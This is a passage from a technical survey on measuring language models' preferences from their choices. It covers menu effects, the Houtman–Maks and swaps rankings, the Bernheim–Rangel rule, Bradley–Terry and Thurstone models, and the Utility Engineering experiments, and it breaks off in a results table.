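Such shifts rarely changed Jev's first choice. For the banking messages, adding an unrelated, random or similar label changed the top pick in 5 to 6% of cases, compared with about 1% when the same call was repeated. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label changed it in 15%. When both original labels were serious contenders, the rates rose to 14–16% for the first three kinds of label and 31% for the paraphrase.

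Luce's condition can be unreasonable when one option paraphrases another. Across the contested cases in the two main datasets, the correct label had an average probability of 0.66 before a paraphrase of the wrong label was added. If the paraphrase attracted as much support as the original, Luce's condition would cut the correct label's probability to about 0.49, even though the paraphrase adds no new idea. Its average was still 0.64 after the addition, and the paraphrase took most of its share from the original wrong label. An observer should want a model to violate Luce's condition in this way.

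Labels that merely resembled the wrong answer also took support from it. This is the opposite of the attraction effect, or decoy effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the original two makes that original option more popular. For example, a portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than portfolio A would act as a decoy for A. Rajput and colleagues rejected the attraction effect for Jev, but they did not test a true decoy, because their added labels were similar to the wrong answer rather than clearly worse than it.

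The distortion grew with the length of the list. With 255 options, most of them irrelevant, the odds typically changed by a factor of 2.8. This is probably because Jev reads all the options together. A second system, which scores each option separately, barely changed its odds when an option was added. A small Qwen model that had the whole list in its prompt, as language models do in most preference experiments, changed its odds by a factor of two to three. Asking Jev a separate yes/no question about each option also removed the effect, but Jev then picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often.

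### Are menu failures commoner than cycles?

Failures across menus must be at least as common as cycles if the observer offers every triple as well as every pair, because each cycle then also produces such a failure. The hiring example shows that these failures can also occur without a cycle. How large the difference in frequency is remains an open question.

Upadhyay, in *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, had four small open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, recommend films using a public dataset of ratings. The models violated transitivity in 5 to 13% of cases, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) in 30 to 59%, and the contraction condition, α, in 37 to 65%. They violated the expansion condition, β, in only 4 to 6%, but β applies only when a model names several options together, so there may have been few cases in which they could violate it.

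| Test | Failure | Observed | With random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasson and colleagues | Cyclic triples | 2% | 25% |
| Upadhyay | Violations of transitivity | 5–13% | 25% |
| Upadhyay | Violations of α | 37–65% | 50% or more |
| PrefGraph | Reversals per triple offered | about 3% | 75% or more |

Some of the gap arises because random picks fail the tests at different rates. For α, a random pick from the smaller menu matches the pick from the larger one at most half the time. For transitivity, three random picks from pairs form a cycle only a quarter of the time. Compared with random picking, Upadhyay's models did much better on transitivity and little or no better on α.

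Ordinary mistakes would also create a gap, even in a model whose preferences don't depend on which other options are listed. Suppose a model ranks A over B over C but makes a mistake in 10% of its picks, and always picks B when it makes a mistake on the full menu. Its choices from the three pairs would form a cycle in 9% of trials, and its choice from the full menu would contradict at least one of those pairwise choices in 26%. So a model with no menu effects could show nearly three times as many menu failures as cycles.

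That is not enough to explain Upadhyay's results. Mistakes frequent enough to produce cycles in 5% of triples would produce a contradiction rate of about 15%. Even a cycle rate of 13% would imply a contradiction rate of only about 37%, at the bottom of the range for α. The films may have come in longer lists, where mistakes are easier to make, but the models' choices probably also depended on which other films were listed.

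Position can widen the gap further, because adding an option moves others. If a model tends to pick the second item on a list, its choice may change because of the new order, even though the new option appears to be the cause. Rajput and colleagues showed their three-option menus in every order and found that few top picks changed.

The choice of model and task matters at least as much. PrefGraph recorded 37 reversals in at most 1,250 triples, far below Upadhyay's rates. In its alert and support scenarios, ten configurations failed to fit a ranking but only five reversals occurred, so some of the failures must have come from cycles among the pairs. Even within one study, a model can do worse than others on one kind of consistency and better on the other. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024), five models, all now superseded,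 ranked the possible answers to exam questions. GPT-4o was the least transitive of the five, yet its rankings changed least when the researchers removed an option.

The evidence supports a gap, but its size is known for only a few systems, and the largest estimate comes from models with at most eight billion parameters. The broadest test of recent models, by Wang and colleagues, used only pairs. For leading proprietary models, the closest evidence on larger menus comes from Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiments. Adding a clearly inferior third asset affected how strongly a model preferred one of the other two assets more than it affected which one the model preferred.

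## What ranking is left when choices contradict each other?

When a model's choices contradict each other, no ranking fits them all. The choices can still reveal a lot about what the model tends to favour, and an observer can learn some of this without explaining why the contradictions occur. One approach is to find the ranking that fits the choices most closely, accepting that some won't fit. The other is to keep only the comparisons that no choice contradicts, which leaves the ranking incomplete.

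Suppose a model chooses among three tasks, a, b and c, as follows:

- From {a, b}, it picks a.
- From {b, c}, it picks b.
- From {a, c}, it picks a.
- From {a, b, c}, it picks c.

The model's choices from the three pairs of tasks fit a ranking with a first, b second and c last. But when offered all three tasks, it picks c. This is a menu reversal rather than a cycle, because adding b to {a, c} changes the model's pick from a to c.

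### The nearest ranking

The simplest way to measure a ranking's distance from the choices is to count the picks that don't fit it. Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks proposed in 1985 that economists drop the fewest observations needed to make the rest consistent. In the example, dropping the pick from the triple leaves three picks that fit a > b > c. Every other ranking requires dropping at least two picks, so the Houtman–Maks method gives only a > b > c.

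This method ignores how badly a pick misfits. An agent that takes its second choice from a menu of ten counts the same as one that takes its tenth. Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, published in 2015, introduced the swaps index to take severity into account. For each pick, the observer counts the options on the menu that a candidate ranking places above the one picked. The best ranking is the one with the smallest total:

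$$I(f) = \min_P \sum_{(A,x)} f(A,x)\,\bigl|\{y \in A : y \,P\, x\}\bigr|$$

Here $f(A,x)$ is the fraction of all observations in which the agent faced menu $A$ and picked $x$. The expression in vertical bars is the number of options $y$ on that menu that $P$ ranks above $x$.

The ranking a > b > c fits every pair but puts both a and b above c, so the pick of c from the triple costs two swaps. The ranking c > a > b fits the triple but misfits two pairs, at one swap each. With equal weight on the four menus, the six possible rankings compare as follows:

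| Ranking | Picks to drop | Swaps |
|---|---|---|
| a > b > c | 1 | 2 |
| a > c > b | 2 | 2 |
| c > a > b | 2 | 2 |
| b > a > c | 2 | 3 |
| b > c > a | 3 | 3 |
| c > b > a | 3 | 3 |

Three rankings tie at two swaps, and a third method, Kemeny's rule, helps to explain why. John Kemeny proposed it in 1959 for combining the rankings of several voters, and it selects the ranking that disagrees with the fewest pairwise judgements. Applied to the three pairs alone, it gives a > b > c with no disagreements. To include the triple, the observer can count the pick of c as two pairwise wins, one over a and one over b. Apesteguia and Ballester show that the swaps index depends only on a table of such wins, so it then selects the same rankings as Kemeny's rule. In the table, a has one win over b and no losses to it, while c has one win and one loss against each of the others. The picks therefore put a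 above b but don't determine where c belongs, so the three tied rankings place c first, second and third.

If every menu is a pair, all three methods agree, because a pick that doesn't fit a ranking always has exactly one option ranked above it. Most preference experiments on language models use only pairs, so the choice of method matters little for them. Ties are still common. Of the 24 inconsistent sets that Wasson and colleagues found, 15 contained a single cyclic triple. Reversing any one of the three picks in the cycle produces a ranking, so three of the 5,040 possible rankings tie as the nearest. The observer can use choice shares to break the tie, by reversing the pick whose share is closest to one half. The observer can also offer the three options together. The nearest ranking is then the one that puts the newly picked option above the other two.

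On human data, the Houtman–Maks and swaps scores usually rank people similarly. Apesteguia and Ballester computed both for 128 people aged 7, 11 or 21 who had each chosen from 11 menus of goods in an earlier experiment. Seventy were fully consistent, and among the other 58 the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.97. The scores can disagree because only the swaps index accounts for severity. One participant had two picks to drop but needed five swaps, while another had three picks to drop and needed three swaps. The first is therefore more consistent by Houtman–Maks but less consistent by the swaps index.

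How often the observer offers each menu can also change the result. Suppose the model in the example always repeats its answers. If the observer offers each pair twice and the triple once, a > b > c is nearest with two swaps, while the rankings it had tied with need three and four. If the observer offers each pair once and the triple twice, c > a > b is nearest by the same margin. Houtman–Maks is less sensitive to these frequencies, but it also switches to c > a > b once the triple comes up more than twice as often as each pair. PrefGraph found that GPT-4o-mini mostly repeats its pick from a given menu, so extra trials of one menu may reveal almost nothing new and still change the nearest ranking. Observers who use these methods should fix the weight of each menu before they see the answers.

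### The cost of an exact answer

Three options can be ranked in only six ways, few enough to check by hand, but twenty can be ranked in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that finding the swaps ranking is equivalent to the linear ordering problem, which economists already knew from sorting industries into a hierarchy of suppliers and buyers. Kemeny's rule leads to the same problem, and Houtman–Maks leads to the minimum set covering problem. Both problems are NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

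For most experiments on language models, this is a minor obstacle. A computer can build the ranking from the top down, and the number of choices contradicted by placing an option next depends on which options are already above it, not on their order. The computer can therefore solve one small problem for each subset of the options instead of checking every ranking, and twenty options have only about a million subsets. For much longer lists, specialised solvers can sometimes find the exact answer, and faster approximate methods usually find a good ranking without proving that it is the best.

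The search also shrinks when the contradictions are confined to a few options. If every option in one group beats every option in another, the nearest ranking under Kemeny's rule places the whole first group above the second, and the computer only has to search within each group. In the 15 sets with a single cycle, that leaves three options to arrange instead of seven. Borda scores, which average each option's share of wins, need no search but can give a different order.

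### Keeping only what no pick contradicts

Bernheim and Rangel (2008) take the second approach in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. They wanted a way to judge what is better for people whose choices are inconsistent, without guessing at the objectives behind those choices. Under their rule, an agent unambiguously chooses x over y if it never picks y when x is available.

In the example, the model never picks b when a is available, so a ranks above b. It picks c from the triple, but a from {a, c} and b from {b, c}, so c is unordered relative to both a and b. The only comparison left is "a over b", which is also the only one on which the three tied swaps rankings agree, though the two approaches don't always match.

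If the data cover every menu, the surviving comparisons can never form a cycle, because any pick from the menu of all the options in a cycle contradicts one of the comparisons. If the observer offers only pairs, a cycle can survive. For example, if the model picks a over b, b over c and c over a, no pick contradicts any of these comparisons, so the Bernheim–Rangel rule returns all three. If the observer then offers all three options together and the model picks a, that pick contradicts "c over a", so this comparison drops out. The rule keeps "a over b" and "b over c" but leaves a and c unordered, because it doesn't require the comparisons to be transitive.

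Bernheim and Rangel also prove that their relation never ranks another option on a menu above the one the agent picked from it. Among all relations with this property, theirs keeps the most comparisons. The Houtman–Maks ranking in the example lacks the property, since it puts c last although the model took c from the full menu.

They illustrate why this restraint can be sensible with a shopper who prefers strawberry jam to any other single flavour, and to taking nothing, but takes nothing when the shop offers thirty flavours. The shopper may be better off with nothing, or the long list may have been overwhelming and strawberry jam the better choice. The choices alone are consistent with both readings, so the rule leaves strawberry jam and taking nothing unordered.

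The rule also covers changes in how the menu is presented. Bernheim and Rangel use the term "ancillary condition" for any feature that may affect the choice but should not affect how an observer evaluates it, such as the order of the options or the labelling of one as the default. A comparison survives only if no pick contradicts it under any of these conditions, which for a language model means every order and wording the observer has tried. The rule correctly leaves no comparisons for a model that always takes the first option listed. The observer may also exclude situations that seem to confuse the agent, but Bernheim and Rangel want an explicit justification for each exclusion.

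Repeated sampling is a serious problem for this approach because one stray pick in a thousand is enough to remove a comparison. At any temperature above zero, a language model gives every listed option some probability, so with enough trials it will pick each option from each menu. The relation therefore loses comparisons as the data grow, and in the limit none remain. The observer can avoid this by applying the rule only to the most frequent pick from each menu, but this treats the rarer picks as errors, and the method was meant to work without a model of errors.

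The two approaches can even point in opposite directions, as Apesteguia and Ballester show with an example that translates into 100 trials on three tasks:

- From metaphors and clues, the model picks metaphors 45 times.
- From clues and sorting, it picks clues 45 times.
- From metaphors and sorting, it picks sorting five times.
- From all three, it picks clues five times.

The ranking that needs the fewest swaps to fit the choices is metaphors > clues > sorting, which needs ten. Any other ranking needs at least 45. The Bernheim–Rangel rule puts sorting above metaphors, because the model never picked metaphors when sorting was available. The swaps ranking overrides five direct observations because of 90 indirect ones. That is reasonable if the model has a ranking and sometimes departs from it, but if it has no ranking, its choices between other pairs of tasks are not evidence of how it compares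 metaphors with sorting.

### How far to trust the nearest ranking

Defenders of the nearest ranking point out that it orders every pair of options, uses all the data, and comes with a number for how badly it fits. Apesteguia and Ballester propose using that number to judge the ranking's credibility. They suggest that the observer can rely on the ranking if the number is low, but advise more caution as it rises, either by concentrating on options with milder contradictions or by adopting a specific model of how the agent chooses.

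With one pick from each of the four menus on three options, there are 24 possible choice functions. Six fit a ranking, twelve need one swap and six need two. The example needs two, the maximum for such data, so its three-way tie deserves little trust. The Houtman–Maks score doesn't distinguish the example from the twelve that need one swap, because all 18 inconsistent choice functions become consistent after dropping one pick.

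A theorem by Apesteguia and Ballester also supports the swaps ranking. Suppose an agent has a ranking but makes mistakes, and for any two options it picks the better one more often than the worse one, counting all the menus that contain both. They prove that the swaps ranking is then the agent's true ranking, and that no other ranking is equally near the choices if the data include every menu. Any wrong ranking must have two neighbouring options in the wrong order. Exchanging them changes the number of swaps only for picks of those two options from menus that contain both, and the total falls because the agent picked the better option more often. Repeating this step leads to the true ranking.

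Many standard models of error meet the condition, including those in which independent noise disturbs each option's value and those in which the agent occasionally picks at random. Models in which the agent overlooks good options may not meet it. Lu and Netzer extended the result to consumers choosing quantities of goods and likewise found that some models of imperfect choice satisfy the condition while others violate it. Houtman–Maks lacks this guarantee because it does not depend on which wrong option the agent picked.

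#### Ties and indecision

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) object in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* that the swaps index doesn't account for indifference and indecision. An agent that finds two options equally good may sensibly choose between them by tossing a coin. Half its picks then contradict the ranking, whichever option is ranked first, so its swaps index is one half, the most irrational score possible with two options.

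Their second example has two agents choosing among three options. The first picks in proportion to fixed values of 20, 19 and 18, so it chooses the better option in each pair only 51 to 53% of the time. The second agent's choices form a cycle, and it chooses the winner of each pair 70% of the time. Over the three pairs, the first agent's nearly even choices require about 1.45 swaps under its best ranking, while the second agent's cycle requires 1.3, so the index rates the cyclic agent as more rational.

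This objection weakens the score more than the ranking. For the first agent, the swaps method still recovers the right order, and only the claim about the agent's rationality is wrong. But when two options really are tied, the method must still put one above the other, and a few stray choices will decide which. An observer who reads the score as a measure of credibility may also distrust a model because it likes several tasks about equally.

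Allowing ties in the ranking does not easily resolve contradictory choices because, as Apesteguia and Ballester note, a ranking in which all options tie would fit any data with no swaps. They allow ties only when some comparisons are known in advance, for example that more of every good is better. Ties also enlarge the search, since ten options have about 102 million rankings with ties, 28 times as many as without.

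Ok and Tserenjigmid measure consistency differently. They take a fraction between zero and one and, for each menu, keep every option that the agent picks at least that fraction as often as its most frequent choice. They then check whether the resulting sets fit a preference that may leave some options uncompared, and repeat this for every fraction. The coin-tosser gets a perfect score on this measure. But a model that always gives the same answer to the same question either passes at every fraction or fails at every fraction, so the measure can't show how inconsistent it is. The model in the worked example fails at every fraction.

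#### When the nearest ranking is wrong

Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, describe an agent whose true ranking the swaps method misses. With some probability, the agent deliberates and takes the best option on the menu. Otherwise it chooses intuitively, picking each option with a probability proportional to a fixed weight, which may reflect how familiar or eye-catching the option is.

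In their example, the true ranking is x > y > z and the agent deliberates 60% of the time. The intuitive weights are 0.25 for x, 0.05 for y and 0.70 for z, so z is the most eye-catching option even though it is the worst. From {y, z}, the agent picks y in about 63% of trials and z in 37%. From all three, it picks x in 70%, z in 28% and y in only 2%, because it picks x when it deliberates and mostly z when it follows intuition. Adding the shares from the two menus gives 0.653 for z and 0.647 for y. The nearest ranking by swaps is therefore x > z > y, although the agent usually picks y over z when those are the only two options.

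The margin is thin, but more trials would only confirm the wrong ranking because the agent's errors are not random. Houtman–Maks happens to find the correct ranking here. Both x > y > z and x > z > y put x first, so they fail to explain the same choices from the triple, and only choices from {y, z} can distinguish them. The Bernheim–Rangel rule ranks no options, because the agent sometimes chooses each option from every menu that contains it. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that the swaps ranking is always correct when the intuitive weights and deliberation order the options the same way. An observer cannot tell from the swaps score alone whether this condition holds.

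The example assumes that the deliberate ranking is the true one. If an observer only wants to summarise the agent's behaviour, the intuitive picks count as much as the others, and x > z > y is a defensible summary. But the observer would be wrong to use it to predict what the agent would choose after more thought, or from {y, z} alone.

### Why coherence is not enough

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalties for inconsistent choices, which measure how far a model's answers are from those of some rational agent. An evaluator could report the penalty as a test result, or a developer could train the model to reduce it. Both uses require only the model's answers to invented problems, not human ratings or correct answers.

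Andrews applies the idea to three kinds of answer, none of which is a pick from a list of tasks.

For probabilities, the penalty is the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from the model's stated odds. If a model gives rain and no rain a 60% chance each, the bettor can bet against both and make 10 cents per dollar staked whether or not it rains.

For purchases, the penalty is the smallest proportion by which the observer must shrink every budget to remove the contradictions. Suppose the model buys basket 1 when basket 2 would have cost 90% of its budget, and buys basket 2 when basket 1 would have cost 80% of its budget. The first purchase implies that the model prefers basket 1, and the second implies that it prefers basket 2. If all budgets shrink to just under 90% of their original size, the model can no longer afford basket 2 in the first case and the contradiction disappears, so the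 penalty is 0.1.

The last penalty applies to investments whose payoff depends on what happens. It measures how far the model's portfolios are from those of an investor with one set of beliefs about the future and one utility function for money. A model can state coherent probabilities and have consistent preferences over certain outcomes but still be penalized, because its investments don't follow from those probabilities and preferences combined.

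These penalties rest on representation theorems, which prove that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective explains it. If a model's penalty is zero, its answers therefore pass every test of that kind of rationality that can be run on them. The penalties are also much easier to calculate than a nearest ranking, because prices and probabilities have a structure that a list of tasks lacks.

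A model may behave consistently, satisfying every axiom, and still have badly wrong beliefs and a utility function nobody would want it to have. Andrews notes that "both could be terrible" and presents the penalties as an addition to other ways of evaluating and training models.

A penalty of this kind does not determine which ranking the model ends up with, as the four picks in the worked example show. Suppose a developer trained the model until its swaps index reached zero. Changing one answer, the pick from the triple, would produce a > b > c. Changing two answers, the picks from {a, c} and {b, c}, would produce c > a > b. Either ranking would bring the index to zero, and so would any of the other four. If c is a task that the model should refuse, the second result is worse than the contradictions it replaced, because the model would now choose c whenever c was available. The new picks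 would also not reveal which ranking, if any, the model had before training.

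## How is a ranking estimated if the inconsistency is noise?

The theorem that supports the nearest ranking assumes an agent that has a ranking and sometimes departs from it by mistake. Psychologists and economists often also specify how the mistakes arise. In a random utility model, every option has a fixed score, each trial adds a new random error to every score, and the agent chooses the option with the highest total. The observer estimates the fixed scores and ranks the options by them. With this extra assumption, the observer can also estimate the strength of each preference and predict choices between pairs that are not in the data.

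### Thurstone, Bradley–Terry and Luce

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the first such model in 1927. An option's value on any one trial follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, independently of the other options, so the share of trials in which $i$ beats $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Many applications give every option the same variance.

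In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds depend only on the difference between two fixed scores:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\lambda_i}}{e^{\lambda_i}+e^{\lambda_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)}}$$

Ernst Zermelo used the Bradley-Terry model to rate chess players in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. When two options' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring option is chosen 73% of the time. A gap of 2 raises that share to 88%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. The observer can calculate the gap from the share by taking the natural logarithm of the odds, so a share of 73% means a gap of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

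The gaps between options' scores add up along a chain of comparisons. If a model picks metaphors over clues in 73% of trials, and clues over sorting in 73%, Bradley–Terry predicts that it picks metaphors over sorting in 88%. Thurstone's model with equal variances predicts 89%, and telling the two predictions apart would take about 4,000 trials of that pair. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) notes that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice.

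Unequal variances matter more. Bradley–Terry and the equal-variance Thurstone model both imply strong stochastic transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two shares. Suppose C's value varies between trials with a variance of 8.5, while A and B have variances of 0.5. With means of 1, 0 and −0.1, A beats B in 84% of trials and B beats C in 51%, but A beats C in only 64%, below the 84% that strong stochastic transitivity requires. The means still determine which option wins each pair more often, so no version of the model allows the true majorities to form a cycle.

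Luce's rule covers menus of any size. Each option has a positive weight $\pi$, and its share on menu $S$ is its part of the total weight:

$$P_S(i) = \frac{\pi_i}{\sum_{k \in S} \pi_k}$$

With weights of 4 for metaphors, 2 for clues and 1 for sorting, metaphors is chosen 67% of the time when clues is the only alternative and 57% of the time when all three are on the menu. Clues falls from 33% to 29%, so the ratio stays at two to one. IIA follows from the formula because the total weight cancels when one share is divided by another. On a menu of two, Luce's rule is the Bradley–Terry model with $\pi = e^{\lambda}$. An observer who only has data from pairs can therefore fit Bradley–Terry without knowing whether IIA holds, but IIA must hold for the same formula to predict choices from longer menus.

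Luce's rule is also a random utility model. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) describes it as Thurstone's idea with a different noise distribution, now usually called the Gumbel distribution. Hamilton and colleagues recount a 1967 interpretation of the difference. If an option's value on a trial is the average of many small impressions, the noise approximately follows a bell curve, which gives Thurstone's model. If the value is the strongest of those impressions, the noise typically follows a Gumbel distribution, which gives Luce's.

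### Fitting the scores

The observer looks for the scores under which the observed picks would have been most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If the model picked $i$ over $j$ in $c_{ij}$ trials, the observer maximises

$$\ell(\lambda) = \sum_{i<j} \left[\,c_{ij}\ln P(i \succ j) + c_{ji}\ln P(j \succ i)\,\right]$$

Only the differences between scores matter, so the observer can set the average score to zero. Koyejo points out in the Stanford lecture slides *Human Preference Models* that standard software can fit both models, using logistic regression for Bradley–Terry and probit regression for Thurstone.

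Suppose an observer offers each pair of three tasks 100 times. The model picks metaphors over clues 73 times, clues over sorting 73 times, and metaphors over sorting 80 times, so metaphors has 153 wins, clues 100 and sorting 47. The maximum-likelihood Bradley–Terry scores are 0.82, 0 and −0.82, which make each task's expected wins equal its total. The fitted shares are 69%, 69% and 84%. None matches the observed share, because under Bradley–Terry two shares of 73% imply a third of 88%, and the model picked metaphors over sorting only 80% of the time.

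Misses this large would occur by chance about one time in seven if Bradley–Terry were true. With 1,000 trials per pair and the same percentages, the probability would be about three in a million. More data can therefore refute the noise model, but only if the observer checks the fit as well as reading the scores.

Scores can completely hide a contradiction. Suppose the model picks metaphors over clues, clues over sorting, and sorting over metaphors, each in 60 of 100 trials. Every task has 100 wins, so all three get the same score, just as they would if every pair had split evenly. This happens because the Bradley–Terry fit depends only on each task's total wins and how often each pair came up. For the same reason, when all pairs come up equally often, the fit gives the same ranking as the Borda score.

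A very consistent model can make the best-fitting scores infinite. If it never rejects metaphors, raising the score for metaphors always makes the data more probable. The scores are finite only if, for every way of dividing the options into two groups, an option from each group was chosen at least once over an option from the other. Language models often give the same answer every time, so an observer may have to add a penalty for extreme scores. The size of a large gap between scores then depends partly on the penalty.

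### How many trials a pair needs

With a finite number of trials, the majority can favour the wrong option:

| True share of the better option | Bradley–Terry gap | Majority of 11 trials is wrong | Majority of 101 trials is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 5% | almost never |
| 60% | 0.4 | 25% | 2% |
| 55% | 0.2 | 37% | 16% |

These errors can produce cycles even when the model has a consistent ranking. Suppose its true rate of choosing A over B is 60%, and the same for B over C. Under Bradley–Terry, it then chooses A over C 69% of the time. With one trial per pair, the three picks form a cycle 22% of the time, almost as often as random picks would. With 11 trials per pair, the majorities form a cycle about 10% of the time, and with 101 trials, less than 0.1% of the time. If noise is the only cause, cycles should disappear as the observer repeats the questions.

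Repeating the questions often fails to remove contradictions. In PrefGraph's tests, for example, GPT-4o-mini mostly repeated its contradictory picks. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) split each answer into the value implied by the best-fitting set of scores, a persistent discrepancy, and random noise, which is the only part that shrinks when more answers are averaged.

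They asked six models about flights, apartments and hotels on behalf of a user whose tastes the prompt described. One question was the most the user would pay for an item. Another was how much the price of one offer would have to change for the user to be indifferent between it and a second offer. If the user would pay at most $300 for one flight and $250 for another, and both have the same listed price, the answer to the second question should be $50. The models' answers showed large, persistent discrepancies, particularly between the two kinds of question.

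These are judgements about someone else's preferences, and their dollar amounts have to be consistent, which is a stricter requirement than agreeing on an order. A model that values x at $50 more than y, y at $50 more than z, and x at only $20 more than z has a consistent ranking but no consistent set of values. That is a problem for an observer who wants to use the gaps between scores, but not for one who wants only the ranking.

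### *Utility Engineering*

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied Thurstone's model to language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, AI systems gaining citizenship in Japan, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They tested 18 open-weight and five proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. In each prompt, they described two outcomes, labelled A and B, asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to answer with one letter. For most experiments, they sampled ten answers per prompt at temperature 1 and pooled the results from both orders of the two outcomes. The models only read about the outcomes, so these are stated preferences.

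Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs. To avoid asking about all of them, Mazeika and colleagues chose pairs adaptively:

1. They drew random pairs so that each outcome appeared equally often, put those questions to the model, and fitted Thurstone's model with a separate mean and variance for each outcome.
2. Among the pairs they had not yet asked about, they looked for outcomes with similar fitted means and few comparisons so far.
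3. They asked about a batch of those pairs, fitted the model again, and repeated the process.

This gave more accurate predictions than asking the same number of questions about random pairs. Unlike in adaptive sorting, a new answer can contradict earlier ones, and the fit has to account for the contradiction.

Other researchers have adopted variations of the approach. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used 12,500 adaptive comparisons for 500 items, about a tenth of the possible pairs, and gave every item the same variance. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) asked about all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, ten times each, instead of selecting pairs adaptively.

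Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more coherent with scale, which they mostly measured by a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. More capable models answered more decisively, and the probability that three random outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% for the largest. In more capable models, the fitted scores also better predicted answers on pairs left out of the fitting, and a gamble's score was closer to the probability-weighted average score of its possible results. In the larger models, a linear formula applied to the internal activations could predict preferences nearly as well as the fitted scores did.

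Changes in presentation made little difference to the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the two models checked. The scores correlated strongly across seven languages, different option labels, and prompts with typing errors or long software logs. Together these results make it very unlikely that the larger models were answering at random. It is harder to establish whether each model had a single ranking of all 500 outcomes.

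### Why a good fit proves less than it seems to

Testing the scores on held-out pairs, which were not used in the fitting, checks that they do more than reproduce the answers they were fitted to. Mazeika and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the scores favoured the same outcome as the model's answers did. The scores can be highly accurate on this test even if the model has no ranking over much of the list, because most random pairs are easy.

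Suppose a model sorts 500 outcomes into ten equal tiers, from catastrophes to great benefits. It always prefers the higher tier but picks at random within a tier. About 90% of pairs come from different tiers, and the fitted scores can predict all of those. They also get half of the remaining pairs right by chance, so total accuracy is 95%. With only four tiers, it would still be 88%. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) held out 5% of pairs and required 85% accuracy on them from each of 28 fits before using the scores to choose outcomes for its experiments. All 28 passed. The paper treats the threshold only as a sanity check, which is appropriate because four tiers with no order inside them would be enough to pass. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) makes the comparisons more demanding by turning outcomes from the same collection into series of graded versions.

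Cycles also reduce accuracy only slightly. In Wasson and colleagues' 15 sets with a single cyclic triple, the best ranking matches 20 of the 21 choices, or 95%. With 500 outcomes there are about 20.7 million triples, so a 1% cycle rate would leave about 207,000 cyclic ones.

The trend with scale also has more than one possible explanation. If a small model has a true ranking but picks the better outcome only 60% of the time, a majority of 11 answers will contradict that ranking on a quarter of pairs, so even perfect scores would be only 75% accurate. A larger model with the same ranking but more decisive answers would look much more coherent on this test. Part of the rise in accuracy may therefore reflect stronger preferences, or answers that depend less on position, rather than fewer contradictions.

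Pooling the two orders turns a constant answer of A into an even split, which Thurstone's model can fit by giving the two outcomes equal means. Mazeika and colleagues found that pooling markedly improved accuracy on held-out pairs. They interpret constant answers as expressing indifference, but that interpretation needs separate evidence.

Held-out pairs also share the format of the pairs used for fitting. If a model always picked the longer description, a score equal to the number of words would predict every new pair perfectly, but the resulting ranking would reveal little about the model's preferences among the outcomes. Held-out pairs don't test whether the scores predict choices from larger menus either. One set of scores can also fit well even if several rankings would fit better. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* reports that several rankings do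 fit better.

A more informative test would score the predictions separately for close and distant pairs, compare predicted and observed shares, and include menus of three or more outcomes.

### Where a language model's noise comes from

With people, the noise in a random utility model is a guess about something nobody can observe. For a language model that answers with a single token, Buchanan and Foster prove that it is exact. The usual sampling rule, called softmax, gives token $i$ a probability proportional to $e^{u_i/\tau}$, where $u_i$ is its logit and $\tau$ is the temperature. They show that this is the same as adding random noise to every score and taking the highest total:

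$$U_i = u_i + \tau\,\varepsilon_i$$

Each $\varepsilon_i$ is an independent draw from a standard Gumbel distribution, which makes the probability that token $i$ ends up highest exactly its softmax probability. For a fixed value of the noise on $i$, the Gumbel formula gives the probability that any one other token ends up below it. Because the draws are independent, these probabilities multiply, and averaging the product over all values of the noise on $i$ gives the softmax probability. This is Luce's rule applied to tokens, with weights $e^{u_i/\tau}$.

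The result is about tokens and holds for every prompt, even one that puts the same portfolio under both letters, and even if the model always answers A. It therefore cannot show that a model has a ranking of the *options*. Within one prompt, the tokens always have a transitive order because their scores are numbers. A different pair of options requires a different prompt, which produces new scores that the sampling rule does not connect to the old ones.

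To connect them, Buchanan and Foster assume that

$$u_i(x) = \kappa V_i + \zeta(x)$$

for every prompt $x$. Here $V_i$ is the value of the option that token $i$ stands for, $\kappa$ converts value into logits, and $\zeta(x)$ is a shift common to all tokens in the prompt. If this holds with the same $V$ for an option wherever it appears, the logits measure a stable ranking. The assumption can fail, and their experiments test it.

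At a temperature near zero, the Gumbel noise vanishes, but any effect of position, wording or added options on the logits remains. In Ford and colleagues' terms, these effects are the persistent discrepancies. For immediate answers, the exact result implies that all the remaining randomness comes from the sampler.

### Six tests on twelve models

Buchanan and Foster tested the assumption with portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, the usual measure of risk. Each test gives a score from 0 to 1, and the table shows the range of average scores across the twelve models.

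| Test | What a score of 1 requires | Range over 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All probability goes to the listed letters | 0.76–1.00 |
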